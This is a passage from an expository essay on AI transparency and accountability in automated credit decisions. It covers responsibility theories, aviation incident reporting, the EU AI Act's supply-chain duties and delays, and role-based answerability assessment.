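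The loan officer may also lack control over the decision, even with an explanation. Suppose he believes that the decorator's business is sound, and he learns from an explanation that a missed payment lowered her score. He can ask her about it, but he may have no authority to approve a loan when the score is below the cutoff, even if he becomes certain that the payment record is wrong. Unless the bank also let him overrule the score or send it back for correction, most of the responsibility would remain with whoever made the rule.

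### Attribution without an explanation

Liability can require less knowledge than blame does. Baum and colleagues concede that a law could hold a developer or user accountable even where nobody is morally responsible. They give the example of strict liability for damage that a car causes. Strict liability makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault. Suppose banks had to compensate everyone they refused because of false data. The decorator would not need to know how the model had weighed her missed payment, or who had entered it, but she would still have to show that the record was false and that the bank had refused her because of it.

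The information also need not reach the public, or even the victim. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that links AI agents to verified people or organisations without revealing their identities to the businesses the agents deal with. When an individual runs an agent, the Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is but not which agents they run. The State Information Center, a government body, knows which agents belong to a reference number but not whose number it is. To find out who runs an agent, a legal authority has to compel both agencies to hand over what they know.

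He and colleagues compare four approaches to making agents accountable: letting people observe what agents do, giving agents public reputations, blocking harmful actions in advance, and tracing actions to a legal person. They consider all four useful but argue that only tracing gives a victim a legal remedy, because people can observe everything an anonymous actor does and still have no one to sue.

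That is a good objection to the view that visibility is enough. It is less informative as a ranking of the four approaches, because He and colleagues rank them by whether each is sufficient for a legal remedy, which naturally requires someone to sue. They also admit that the person an agent leads to may be a front for someone else, and that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone. Some of them work for organisations that help run the system. They wrote before its public launch, so they report no measurements of how well it works in use.

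The design still helps clarify the knowledge claim. If an agent made a fraudulent purchase, a court could learn who was behind it even though the seller never did. Attribution therefore requires information to reach whoever does the attributing. Besides an identity, the court would need information to establish what the agent did and whether this caused the loss.

The decorator has the opposite problem from the cheated seller. She has always known which bank refused her, so she has a defendant, but she can't see what the bank did.

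### Responsibility to the person affected

Most discussions of responsibility are about who is responsible *for* an outcome. Coeckelbergh also asks whom that person is responsible *to*, and answers that it is the people affected by the decision, who can reasonably ask "Why?" The banker who cannot explain a refusal therefore fails in two ways, because he doesn't know what he is doing and can't answer the applicant.

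In Coeckelbergh's view, this answer has to come from a person. Technical explanations of a model matter because they help that person to respond, and the model needs to be only as transparent as this requires. The person should select what the applicant wants and needs to know rather than recount everything that contributed to the decision, which may mean asking applicants what kind of explanation would help them. Where machines act so quickly that it is always too late to ask "Why?", as in high-frequency trading, Coeckelbergh suggests that society should reconsider whether to allow so much automation.

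This supports the purpose claim better than an argument from blame does. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates answerability from blameworthiness and notes that someone can owe an explanation for a failure even when it would be unfair to blame them. So the bank could owe the decorator an answer even if all its employees had acted sensibly, because the refusal's effect on her plans is enough reason for her to ask.

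Coeckelbergh assumes that only humans can be responsible, because AI systems lack freedom and consciousness, but does not defend this assumption at length. Sebastião and Dias include the AI system itself among the entities to which people assign responsibility. This disagreement makes little difference to the decorator, because even if the model could be responsible, she would still need the bank to correct her file or pay her compensation.

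An answer may not always be enough. Baum and colleagues consider whether April needs only someone who can give reasons for the decision and regret it. They conclude that a victim of discrimination should also be able to resent and blame somebody. An answer and a correction seem enough for an honest mistake about a payment. But if the decorator discovered that the model gave women lower scores, she could reasonably want someone to blame as well.

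### Confidential reporting in aviation

For half a century, aviation authorities have promised people that they won't be punished for what they disclose, because the authorities want more information. These promises would make no sense if the purpose of transparency were to establish who is to blame.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning anyone else.

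The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules, to run a confidential reporting system. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report incidents, including their own mistakes. Analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter, warn organisations that can act on urgent hazards, and add the most relevant reports to a public database. Since 1976, NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts.

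The system limits punishment without abolishing it. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency does not use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation. But it waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent, the person has no other violation on record from the previous five years, and they reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or cases that reveal a lack of competence.

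Denmark's experience provides some evidence that such protection matters. In 1997 the country's freedom-of-information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of its incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level (Christensen, 2007, *Learning from Incidents*). A law that took effect in 2001 made reporting confidential and protected reporters from prosecution based on their reports. Over the following two years, reports about flight operations rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

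The same law made reporting compulsory, so nobody can tell how much of the increase in reports came from confidentiality. The compulsory reporting rule can't explain the earlier fall, although other changes could have affected the figures, which come from one small country. Dekker and Laursen describe a similar pattern elsewhere. Reporting systems that became confidential received many more reports, while those whose contributors faced exposure, for example in court proceedings, received far fewer or almost none.

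The European Union (2014) later took the same approach in Regulation 376/2014, which states that the sole objective of incident reporting is prevention and "not to attribute blame or liability". Its definition of "just culture", quoted in *Procedural Justice for All*, protects front-line staff from punishment for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. A European Commission review found that airlines and others were submitting more and better reports, but that the just culture provisions had been difficult to apply.

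If responsibility means blame, these systems are a clear counterexample to the purpose claim, because they make it harder to find out who was at fault and people still use the information to prevent accidents. The Danish case also shows that transparency to one audience can reduce transparency to another, since the authority that most needed the reports began to receive fewer when the public gained access to them.

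A defender of the purpose claim could reply that aviation still involves responsibility, because the FAA undertakes to correct the defects that reports reveal and everyone involved has duties for the future. That is true, but it changes the claim. In the new version, the reports help people do their jobs well, which doesn't require knowing who made the original mistake.

Banks should not expect the same protection for everything they disclose. Aviation authorities need pilots to volunteer information that might otherwise never come out, whereas a bank's refusal rates and logs are already in its computers, and a regulator can demand them. But loan officers know things that no log contains, such as which refusals seemed wrong to them. A confidential reporting system could let them tell the regulator without giving the bank immunity for the refusals.

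Much ordinary disclosure has nothing to do with blame either. Since 2006, researchers and other members of the public have searched NASA's database more than 420,000 times. A researcher could study the vendor's error rates to find out why credit models misjudge people with irregular incomes. A self-employed person choosing between two banks might want the same figures before either bank has refused her credit. She can rely on them only if somebody vouches for them, so useful disclosure requires someone to be responsible, even when its purpose is not to hold anyone responsible.

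### Can a duty exist before anyone has it?

In the loan case, it seems obvious that transparency depends on someone being responsible, because the bank and the vendor could otherwise each leave the explaining to the other. But people can argue that certain information ought to be public even if no one has yet been given the job of publishing it.

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three dimensions of responsibility. People can be liable for actions they have taken, they can have a duty of care for a task, and they can owe others a justification for what they do. All three could apply to the decorator's loan. The vendor might be liable for a faulty model, while the bank has a duty to keep its records accurate and owes her reasons for the refusal.

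Buddeberg thinks that debates about AI concentrate on liability and, to a lesser extent, justification. Buddeberg adds a shared responsibility that exists before anyone assigns particular duties, drawing on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young. Apel held that everyone who takes part in public communication is responsible for uncovering problems and ensuring that someone is assigned to solve them. Young held that everyone whose actions help maintain an injustice shares responsibility for changing it, though not equally.

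One of Buddeberg's main examples is the work of people who prepare data for AI systems, often in East Africa and South-East Asia. Many have very short contracts, work extremely long hours and earn little. Few users know about this work, and Buddeberg, citing a 2024 study, writes that companies deliberately obscure it. If no rule requires anyone to publish information about these conditions, then on a strict version of the bearer claim, nobody has failed in a duty of transparency, because no such duty exists. On Buddeberg's account, companies, users and legislators already share a responsibility to make the conditions known and to decide who must report them.

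This explains how people can justify new transparency duties. For instance, before Article 53 of the AI Act required developers to publish a summary of their training data, people could argue that they should. The weakness of shared responsibility is that each person can easily leave it to the others. Buddeberg accepts that people with more power to act bear more responsibility, but gives no method for dividing it between a company and its customers.

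Buddeberg also writes that shared responsibility has no fixed authority to which people must answer, so it is not accountability in Bovens's sense. The decorator cannot file a complaint against everyone who takes part in public communication. To enforce a right to an explanation, she needs a particular organisation that owes her one. The law can identify that organisation by a role, such as "deployer", without naming the bank.

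### Does a disclosure have to say who is responsible?

Sweden's press law of 1766 let people see each judge's vote beside the judge's name, while NASA removes the names from its incident reports. Both practices make sense, because someone who has lost a case may want to know which judges voted against them, but a pilot reading about a confusing airport approach needs to know about the hazard and doesn't need to know who reported it.

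Explanations of AI decisions often leave out who is responsible. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that explanations produced after a decision identify the inputs that influenced it but provide no "explicit locus of responsibility". It proposes a system whose designers build in reasoning that people can inspect from the start. Such a system might show the decorator which rule led the bank to refuse her loan, but it would not by itself show who had adopted the rule or who could change it. The bank could add that information to its letter in one sentence, without altering the model.

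She needs to know which organisation made the decision and who can correct it. The officer's name would help her much less. She might well blame him because he is the person she met, but he had little control over the score and none over the cutoff.

### When nobody is to blame for the refusal

Suppose again that the missed payment in the decorator's file belongs to another customer. The bank had carefully tested its method for matching records, which had never failed before. The vendor's model calculated the score correctly from the data it received, and the officer followed the bank's rule. Nobody deserves blame, but the bank has still refused the decorator because of someone else's missed payment.

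The bank has a reason to show her the file even though doing so would not help attribute blame. She would recognise at once that the payment was not hers, and no one else is as likely to notice. The purpose claim therefore fails as a general account of why transparency matters, although attribution is one good reason for it. The claim is more plausible if responsibility means owing an answer.

The knowledge claim is more convincing. To conclude that nobody was to blame, an investigator would have to know how the bank had tested its matching method, what data the model had received and what the officer knew. Clearing people of blame can take as much information as blaming them. The claim is weaker for liability, because a law could make the bank compensate the decorator without any inquiry into what its employees knew.

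The decorator wants a particular organisation to open her file and correct it, and the bearer claim also holds for that. It fails only for the earlier question of whether such a duty ought to exist. The content claim holds in a reduced form. The bank doesn't have to say who was at fault, and in this case nobody was, but its letter does have to tell her who can correct the record.

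## Who owes information to whom when several organisations are involved?

The bank can correct the decorator's payment record but knows little about how the vendor built the model that scored her, and the vendor has never heard of her. A rule that "the system must be transparent" does not specify which of them must give what information to whom.

The chain may also be longer. Suppose the vendor's next version uses another company's language model to read applicants' bank statements. Five parties then have a stake in the decorator's score: the model developer, the vendor, the bank, the regulator and the decorator herself. If the language model overlooks part of her income, she will see only a refusal from the bank, which is two companies removed from the model's developer.

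### The AI Act's duties along the chain

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists credit scoring that denies people a loan as a high-risk use of AI. The vendor is therefore the provider of a high-risk system, and the bank is its deployer. Their duties will apply from 2 December 2027, and most require them to pass information one step along the chain.

| Who gives | Who receives | What | Article |
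|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Vendor | The information, technical access and help that they agree in writing | 25 |
| Vendor | Authorities | Technical documentation | 11 |
| Vendor | Bank | Instructions for use | 13 |
| Bank | Vendor and authorities | Warnings about risks and serious incidents | 26 |
| Bank | Its workers | Notice that they will be subject to a high-risk system | 26 |
| Bank | Decorator | Notice that it is using a high-risk system in a decision about her | 26 |

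Article 11 requires the vendor to write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and lets the authorities check it. The article gives neither the bank nor the decorator a right to read this documentation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets more companies use a simplified form, including some with up to 749 employees. A firm that sells scoring software could easily be that small. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law worries in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that this will limit scrutiny, although the Commission has yet to define "simplified".

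Article 12 requires the system to be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its life. Under Article 26, the bank must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, as part of the records that financial law already requires. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, however, the vendor may control the most detailed logs.

Article 13 matters most to the bank. The system must be transparent enough for a deployer to interpret its output and use it properly, and it must come with instructions. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight, as well as how to collect and read the logs. Where appropriate, they must also cover the training data and how well the system works for particular groups. The vendor's warning about self-employed applicants falls under this last requirement, but because it applies only "where appropriate",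 the vendor has some room to leave the warning out.

The bank must follow those instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Article 26* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires it to ensure that any input data it controls are "relevant and sufficiently representative". That wording does not mention accuracy. A missed payment is relevant to a loan even if it was somebody else's, so the decorator would do better to rely on her right under data protection law to have false data corrected.

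The bank also has to give the vendor some information. If it has reason to think that the model may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, the bank must tell the vendor and the authorities and stop using the model. The bank must also monitor the model, but it satisfies that duty by following the governance rules in financial law. How much the vendor learns about everyday errors may therefore depend on those rules and on its contract with the bank.

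The duty to inform workers covers people who are subject to a high-risk system at work. The loan officer probably has no right to this notice, because the credit model he uses scores his customers rather than him. He would have that right if the bank bought a high-risk system to rate its loan officers.

The decorator's notice is also limited, since the bank has to tell her only that it is using such a system. To get reasons, she would have to ask the bank under Article 86, and the vendor owes her no answer under either article. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) criticises a similar arrangement in government. It argues that citizens who can question the administration, but not the developer whose goals shaped its software, get answers that lack substance. The argument rests partly on democratic self-government, which a private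 bank does not have to provide. The practical problem still applies to the loan, because the bank can pass on only what it has learned from the vendor.

### When a company changes someone else's system

A deployer can become the provider. If the bank sold the model under its own name or substantially modified it, Article 25 would make the bank the provider. The vendor would no longer count as the provider of that version but would have to help the bank comply.

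Under the Omnibus, this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and targeted access for testing. An initial provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception would not help a vendor whose credit model was high-risk from the start, but it could help the developer of the language model that reads bank statements.

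The vendor and its suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and access that the vendor needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. This duty is sensible because a vendor can't warn the bank about a component's failures if it has no way to learn about them. But the Act leaves the terms to the parties, and a small vendor may have little power to negotiate with a large model developer.

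### Penalties

A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Standard Intelligence's *Deployer handbook*. Providers risk the same maximum fine for breaching Article 16. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces that article, which makes providers responsible for meeting the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 11, 12 and 13. Article 99, which sets the fines, therefore covers those three articles without listing them separately.

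Large companies face the higher of the two amounts, and smaller ones face the lower. The Omnibus extended the lower amount to mid-sized companies. It also added the supply-chain duties in Article 25 to the breaches that can be fined, so a model developer that withholds information it owes the vendor now risks a fine as well as a contract dispute. Misleading an authority that has requested information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

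These amounts could deter a bank, but they are less help to the decorator, who would receive none of the money and might not know that anyone had broken a rule.

### Why the duties start late

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit models and recruitment tools, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it postponed the duties by a year, to 2 August 2028.

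The European Parliament and Council say they postponed the start date mainly because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and bodies that would check compliance. They argue that keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably. The Commission had first proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards, with a final deadline, but Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Fixed dates let companies plan, but the rules will apply even if the standards are not ready.

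Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the proposed delay and wanted bolder changes. The European consumer organisation BEUC described the proposal as deregulation that would almost exclusively benefit large technology companies. After the deal, a group of non-governmental organisations argued in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* that delaying safeguards delays accountability, since companies are already using AI in sensitive areas such as policing and health. They also complained that the evidence was weak and that there was no proper impact assessment.

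Missing standards justify postponing only some duties. A vendor may reasonably want to know how to measure accuracy before it risks a fine for measuring it wrongly. But a bank doesn't need a technical standard to write "we used a scoring model to assess your application" in a letter, or to keep its logs for six months. Lawmakers could have let these simpler duties start on time, but they postponed all the duties together.

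The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. These systems come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. ECNL expects providers to rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline. The Omnibus clarifies that one unit sold in time exempts later units of the same type and model, so the vendor could keep selling its current model to new banks after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, but systems for private banks have no such deadline.

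The decorator might therefore never benefit from Articles 11 to 13 or Article 26. Read literally, the exemption could also remove her right to an explanation under Article 86, because it limits how the whole regulation applies to older systems. Her rights under data protection law would remain. The exemption could last for many years if retraining a model on new borrowers doesn't count as a significant change to its design. If it does count, a vendor may put off useful updates to stay exempt.

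The public will also have to wait for information. The Act requires companies to register high-risk systems in an EU database, but Henning reports in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (2026) that the Commission will not set it up until the second half of 2027. Providers that judge their systems not to be high-risk must still register them, but under the Omnibus they no longer have to publish their justification in the database. Unlike the delay, this change is permanent, and it makes doubtful judgements harder for outsiders to challenge.

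### Transparency as a relation

Even if every company met its duties on time, a list of documents would not show whether each person in the chain could find out what they need to know. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) approaches this problem by treating an automated decision as a process that involves people as well as software, begins before the decision and continues after it. Explanations of a model often leave out too much of that process for a regulator to oversee it. The paper therefore proposes dividing the process into technical and organisational steps and deciding what record each step needs for later review.

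In the loan case, the records would run from why the bank bought the model and set its cutoff at 600 to what it did when the decorator complained. An automatic log covers only what happened between those two points.

*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) adds a way to test whether the information is sufficient. It defines transparency as a relation between a system and a role, such as job candidate or auditor. A system is transparent to a role to the degree that its structure can settle the role's legitimate questions, which come from the role's rights, duties and practical responsibilities. The paper calls this "answerability", which here refers to whether an answer exists, not to who owes reasons to whom.

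One way to find out which questions a system can settle is to draw the decision process as a network. A *site* is a place that holds information, such as a CV, a score or a shortlist. A *channel* is a step that turns information at some sites into information at others, such as an interview or a calculation. People and software can both operate channels, so the same diagram can include a committee meeting and a neural network. An assessor who knows more about a channel can replace it with several smaller ones.

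On this account, a question is a set of possible answers, and it is settled when only one of them fits the network. Brännström and colleagues illustrate this with an AI recruitment tool. They ask whether the tool uses candidates' CVs in its scores, and the answer is no because the network has no path from the CV to the score. Whether scoring is automatic stays open, because the network contains three automatic channels and one in which a person does the scoring. When they ask how the tool scores free-text answers, they find a single channel with no further detail.

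They use the network for three kinds of analysis:

- In a *structural* analysis, they check what the design of one system settles by itself.
- In a *compositional* analysis, they place the provider's system inside the deployer's process and check what the combination settles.
- In a *role-dependent* analysis, they check what a particular person could settle with the access that person has.

The role-dependent analysis describes each role by the questions that whoever fills it needs answered, what they know about how the process works, and which actual values they can look up. For example, the loan officer can see the decorator's score of 540, but he does not know what it measures because he does not know how the process works.

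They also rule out explaining a result by its known factors when any step is hidden. Suppose the bank knows that income, years in the job and missed payments feed into the score, but the vendor also makes an adjustment it has not described. The bank then cannot say that the three known factors produced the score of 540, even if that looks like an explanation, because the adjustment may have overridden them.

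The summary treats transparency as a matter of degree, but the formal definition is stricter. It counts a system as transparent to a role only if the role can settle every one of its questions. The summary's version is more useful in practice, since hardly any organisation would meet the formal definition.

### A recruitment tool at the boundary between two organisations

Brännström and colleagues tested the method on a commercial recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. They interviewed recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the provider's representatives for more than ten hours in total, and read documents from both the municipality and the provider. In the municipality's existing process for senior posts, recruiters and the hiring manager scored CVs separately, then met to choose a shortlist. Tests, interviews and reference checks followed. The tool instead interviews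 candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks the candidates.

They compared three ways of combining the two. In the first, the tool would handle only applications and basic requirements, and people would assess everyone who passed. In the second, its ranking would also replace the staff's own scores at the shortlist meeting. In the third, the ranking would replace the meeting as well, and only the highest-ranked candidates would be interviewed. The table gives four of their 24 questions.

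| Question | Before the tool | Tool handles intake | Ranking informs the meeting | Ranking replaces the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | Answerable | Answerable | Partly | Partly for candidates above the cutoff, blocked for the rest |
| HR manager: which steps touch personal data, and can we trace it? | Answerable | Answerable | Blocked | Blocked |
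| HR manager: is the process designed to treat everyone the same way? | Answerable | Answerable | Partly | Partly |
| Appeals assessor: do the logs show that staff followed the procedure? | Blocked | Blocked | Partly | Partly |

The software was identical in all three arrangements, so a certificate for the tool alone could not have revealed these differences. The last row shows that AI does not always make decisions more opaque. The tool left better records than the municipality's shortlist discussions, which nobody could reconstruct later because the municipality had kept only limited scores and personal notes.

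The most serious problem on the provider's side was that the results did not show whether software or a person had scored a candidate. The tool scored most candidates automatically but sent a minority to outsourced human evaluators. The provider's documentation described when this happened, but a recruiter reading the results could easily mistake a person's judgement for the software's. The two kinds of score mean different things, because the software judged each answer separately, while human evaluators let earlier answers influence how they scored later ones.

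Brännström and colleagues imagine an appeal by a candidate who gave two hostile answers, followed by sixteen good ones that all scored poorly. The appeals assessor can see from the answers and scores that something is odd. Perhaps a human evaluator took offence at the hostile answers, but the assessor cannot find out whether a person or the software did the scoring. The candidate probably imagines a single AI interviewer following the whole conversation, and so would not think to ask.

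Both problems were simple to fix. After the assessment, the municipality began to log its informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates a person had scored. Each change helped several roles. This is the best evidence for the method, but it comes from one case in which both organisations were keen to cooperate. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm, which was paid for the assessment but not for the research.

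### What the method leaves out

The largest omission by Brännström and colleagues, a deliberate one, is whether the person who receives an answer understands it. They argue that an answer has to exist before anyone can explain it well, and that people tend to be able to follow the answers to questions tied to their own role. The first point is right, but the second is doubtful for someone like the decorator, who has a right to know why the bank refused her and no training in credit scoring. If the bank sent her the vendor's full formula and all her data, her question might count as settled even though she didn't understand the answer. The model would still not be transparent to her under the definition that Hayes and colleagues use, which requires understandable information.

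The method also depends on which questions the assessor accepts as legitimate. If the bank decided that applicants need to know only whether they got the loan, its process would count as fully transparent to them under this method. Brännström and colleagues leave the choice of questions to lawyers and other experts, and report that many organisations struggle to say what their transparency duties are.

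A network can also misrepresent what people do. In one of their examples, a hiring manager quietly lets friends through the shortlist meeting. The drawing would show these candidates passing the same assessment as everyone else. An assessor can add the hidden route to the network, but only after someone suspects it exists.

### A question that neither the vendor nor the bank can answer alone

The decorator could ask whether the bank refused her while lending to salaried people who were just as likely to default as she was. The question is legitimate because her livelihood depends on the loan, and the regulator would want the answer too.

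A network of the loan process shows why it is hard to settle who owes information to whom. The vendor has the records of several hundred thousand past borrowers, so it can work out how often people with a given score and occupation failed to repay. But it does not know where the bank set its cutoff or whom the bank refused. The bank knows both, but it refuses applicants who score below 600, so it never learns whether they would have repaid.

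Suppose the vendor's records show that 6% of self-employed borrowers with scores from 500 to 599 defaulted, the same share as among salaried borrowers with scores from 600 to 699. The vendor might think this is harmless because lenders are free to set different cutoffs, while the bank might think its single cutoff is fair because it treats every score alike. Only someone who knew both the default rates and the bank's cutoff could see that the bank was refusing self-employed people who were as safe as salaried people it accepted. If the bank had turned away 200 of them in a year, about 188 would probably have repaid.

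Even the combined answer would be uncertain. The self-employed people in the vendor's records had all received loans from some lender, perhaps because they had strengths that the score did not capture. The self-employed people the bank refused might default more often than they did. The regulator could treat the figures as grounds for an investigation but not as proof of unfairness.

Article 13 of the AI Act could lead the vendor to report how well the model works for self-employed people, but one overall accuracy figure would not be enough. The bank would need a table in the instructions showing default rates for each range of scores, broken down by occupation, so that it could compare them with its own cutoff. It could ask for this table in its contract without waiting for December 2027, and would have a commercial reason to do so because it loses money on every good borrower it turns away.

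The regulator could also ask each company for its part of the information. The decorator is unlikely to prompt the regulator to ask, because she has no reason to suspect that the same score can mean different risks for different people, so the bank and the regulator would have to think of the question themselves.

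## Why can a system be open to view while nobody answers for it?

Suppose the bank and the vendor do think of the question. They combine their figures and publish them on the bank's website, showing that the cutoff turns away about 188 self-employed people a year who would probably have repaid. The decorator reads this, but she still can't make either company change the cutoff, reconsider her application or answer her letters.

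Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* helps explain her position. They argue that seeing a system is not enough to govern it, and base this on the ten limitations of transparency they consider most common and entrenched.

### Ten limitations of transparency

Disclosure may come without the power to force change. People who expose wrongdoing often hope to shame those responsible into acting differently, which works only on people who mind exposure. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The industry has so far withstood calls for transparency, partly because data often cannot be traced to its source once it enters the brokers' market. If corruption continues after everyone knows about it, exposure may make people more cynical and perhaps more corrupt.

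Disclosure can also do harm, or hide what it is supposed to reveal. The organisers of the Underground Railroad, which helped enslaved Americans escape, depended on secrecy. An organisation that has to share its records can print them on hundreds of reams of paper, so that anyone looking for evidence must search them by hand. Ananny and Crawford add that people often present a false choice between complete secrecy and complete openness. WikiLeaks released an entire database of Afghan war logs and redacted some of it only when its journalism partners insisted. Edward Snowden instead let journalists he trusted decide which surveillance documents to publish.

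Transparency leaves a lot of work to individuals. To compare lenders, the decorator would have to find each one's figures, interpret them and hope that they all measured the same things. The ideal assumes a market of rational people with perfect information, which Ananny and Crawford call "a persistent fiction". They also found little good research to confirm that transparency builds trust, and in Schilke and Reimann's later experiments, people had less trust in those who disclosed that they used AI. People who hold information can also distrust those who would receive it. Leonardo da Vinci kept the details of his submarine designs to himself because he feared that people would use them for murder at sea.

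Even people who can see a system may not understand it. Professionals sometimes make a show of openness while guarding their expertise, and tobacco companies used public scientific information to keep raising doubts about the effects of smoking. Ananny and Crawford also draw on research into how children learn with construction kits that hide some processes and let them manipulate others. The kits are designed this way because people learn how a complex system behaves by interacting with it. The loan officer would learn more from changing an applicant's years in the job and seeing how the score changes than from reading the vendor's code.

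The remaining limitations are that full access to a system may not reveal the cause of a fault, and that published information can go out of date. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as "gorillas", its engineers had full access to the system but could not say precisely where the problem arose. If the vendor retrains its model every month, the code and data it published in January no longer match the model in use when the decorator applies in June.

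Several of these limitations result from bad disclosure. Better documents, written for the right readers, would replace the unsorted paper and reduce the burden on individuals. But the lack of power would remain even if disclosure were perfect. For example, the bank can ignore its figure of 188 even though the figure is accurate, relevant and easy to understand.

### Looking across the system

Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system as well as inside it. They treat an algorithmic system as an "assemblage" of people, code, data, practices and norms, whose effects come from how these connect. Someone who looks only inside the credit model finds weights and a formula, but misses that the vendor trained the model mostly on salaried employees, that the bank uses one cutoff for everyone, and that the loan officer has ten minutes for each application and may not overrule the score.

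They also turn each limitation into a question about accountability. If a company can ignore exposure, people should ask what gives it that power. If transparency depends on individuals to provide oversight, people should ask whether they have the skills, motivation and organisations to do it. If even people who can see all of a system cannot explain its failures, people should ask whether anyone should use it, or build it at all. The last question is the most practical because it could lead to a decision not to buy the model.

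This approach gives regulators little to enforce. A regulator can establish that a log is missing and fine the bank for it, but proving that the bank had failed to look across its assemblage would be much harder. The approach may even help companies avoid responsibility, because a bank could blame the connections between the parts, which nobody in particular answers for. Ananny and Crawford insist that making one part visible is not the same as holding the whole accountable, but they leave building a working model of accountability as a next step.

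Legislators could make the idea enforceable by requiring a record of each step, including the human ones, as Cobbe and colleagues propose. They could also make one party responsible for the whole system, much as a shop has to replace a faulty kettle whichever supplier made the broken part. The customer doesn't need to inspect the kettle or trace its supply chain.

### Which transparency leads to which accountability?

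Fox (2007) drew the distinction between soft accountability (having to answer) and hard accountability (also facing sanctions or claims for compensation) in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*. Fox also distinguishes clear from fuzzy transparency. Transparency is *clear* when it provides reliable information about how an institution performs and who is responsible for what. It is *fuzzy* when the information is unreliable, is public only in name or does not show how the institution behaves in practice.

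With these distinctions, Fox replaces the general question of whether transparency produces accountability with a more specific one, about which kinds of transparency lead to which kinds of accountability, and under what conditions. The loan case shows why the conditions matter:

| What the bank does | What others can do about it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Announces that it is "committed to responsible AI" | Nothing | Fuzzy transparency, no accountability |
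| Publishes refusal rates by occupation and names the director who sets the cutoff | Nothing | Clear transparency, no accountability |
| Publishes the same figures | An ombudsman can make the director explain them | Clear transparency, soft accountability |
| Publishes the same figures | The ombudsman can also fine the bank or order compensation | Clear transparency, hard accountability |

The bank discloses the same information in the last three rows. Only the ombudsman's power changes, and the bank cannot provide that power by publishing more. Clear information still matters, because an ombudsman who had only the slogan about responsible AI would hardly know what to ask.

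*Does more transparency improve accountability?* (Zúñiga, 2018), an evidence review for the anti-corruption research centre U4, supports this modest view. It reports studies in which transparency was sometimes a precondition of accountability. The relationship between the two depends on how far people design them to support each other. A law that orders companies to publish figures but gives nobody the power to act on them provides for transparency without providing for accountability.

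### Many hands, bugs, scapegoats and disclaimers

Even an ombudsman with strong powers needs to know whom to question. Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), and *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) takes them as its starting point.

The best-known reason is the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it. Suppose a credit bureau reported a missed payment with a name but no date of birth. The bank's software wrongly matched it to a decorator applying for a loan, the vendor's model gave it a heavy weight, and the bank's rules stopped the loan officer from overruling the score. She would have got the loan if any one of these steps had gone differently. But each party can truthfully say that it followed normal practice and expected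 the others to catch mistakes. A complete public record would show all four steps but would not settle who owed her an answer.

Bugs are a barrier when people treat software errors as nobody's fault. The bank could publish a thorough report on the mismatched payment and still describe the error as the sort all software makes. Scapegoating means shifting blame to a convenient target, such as the computer, as when the officer tells the decorator that "the system" refused her. Ownership without liability means benefiting from a system while disclaiming responsibility for its harms. The vendor might own the model, charge for every score and state in its contract that it accepts no liability for errors, and publishing the contract would not make the vendor liable.

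Nguyen and colleagues object that researchers have usually studied these barriers one at a time, although the barriers reinforce one another. For example, a longer supply chain gives each company more suppliers to blame and makes it harder to trace what happened.

### When the blame falls on whoever is nearest

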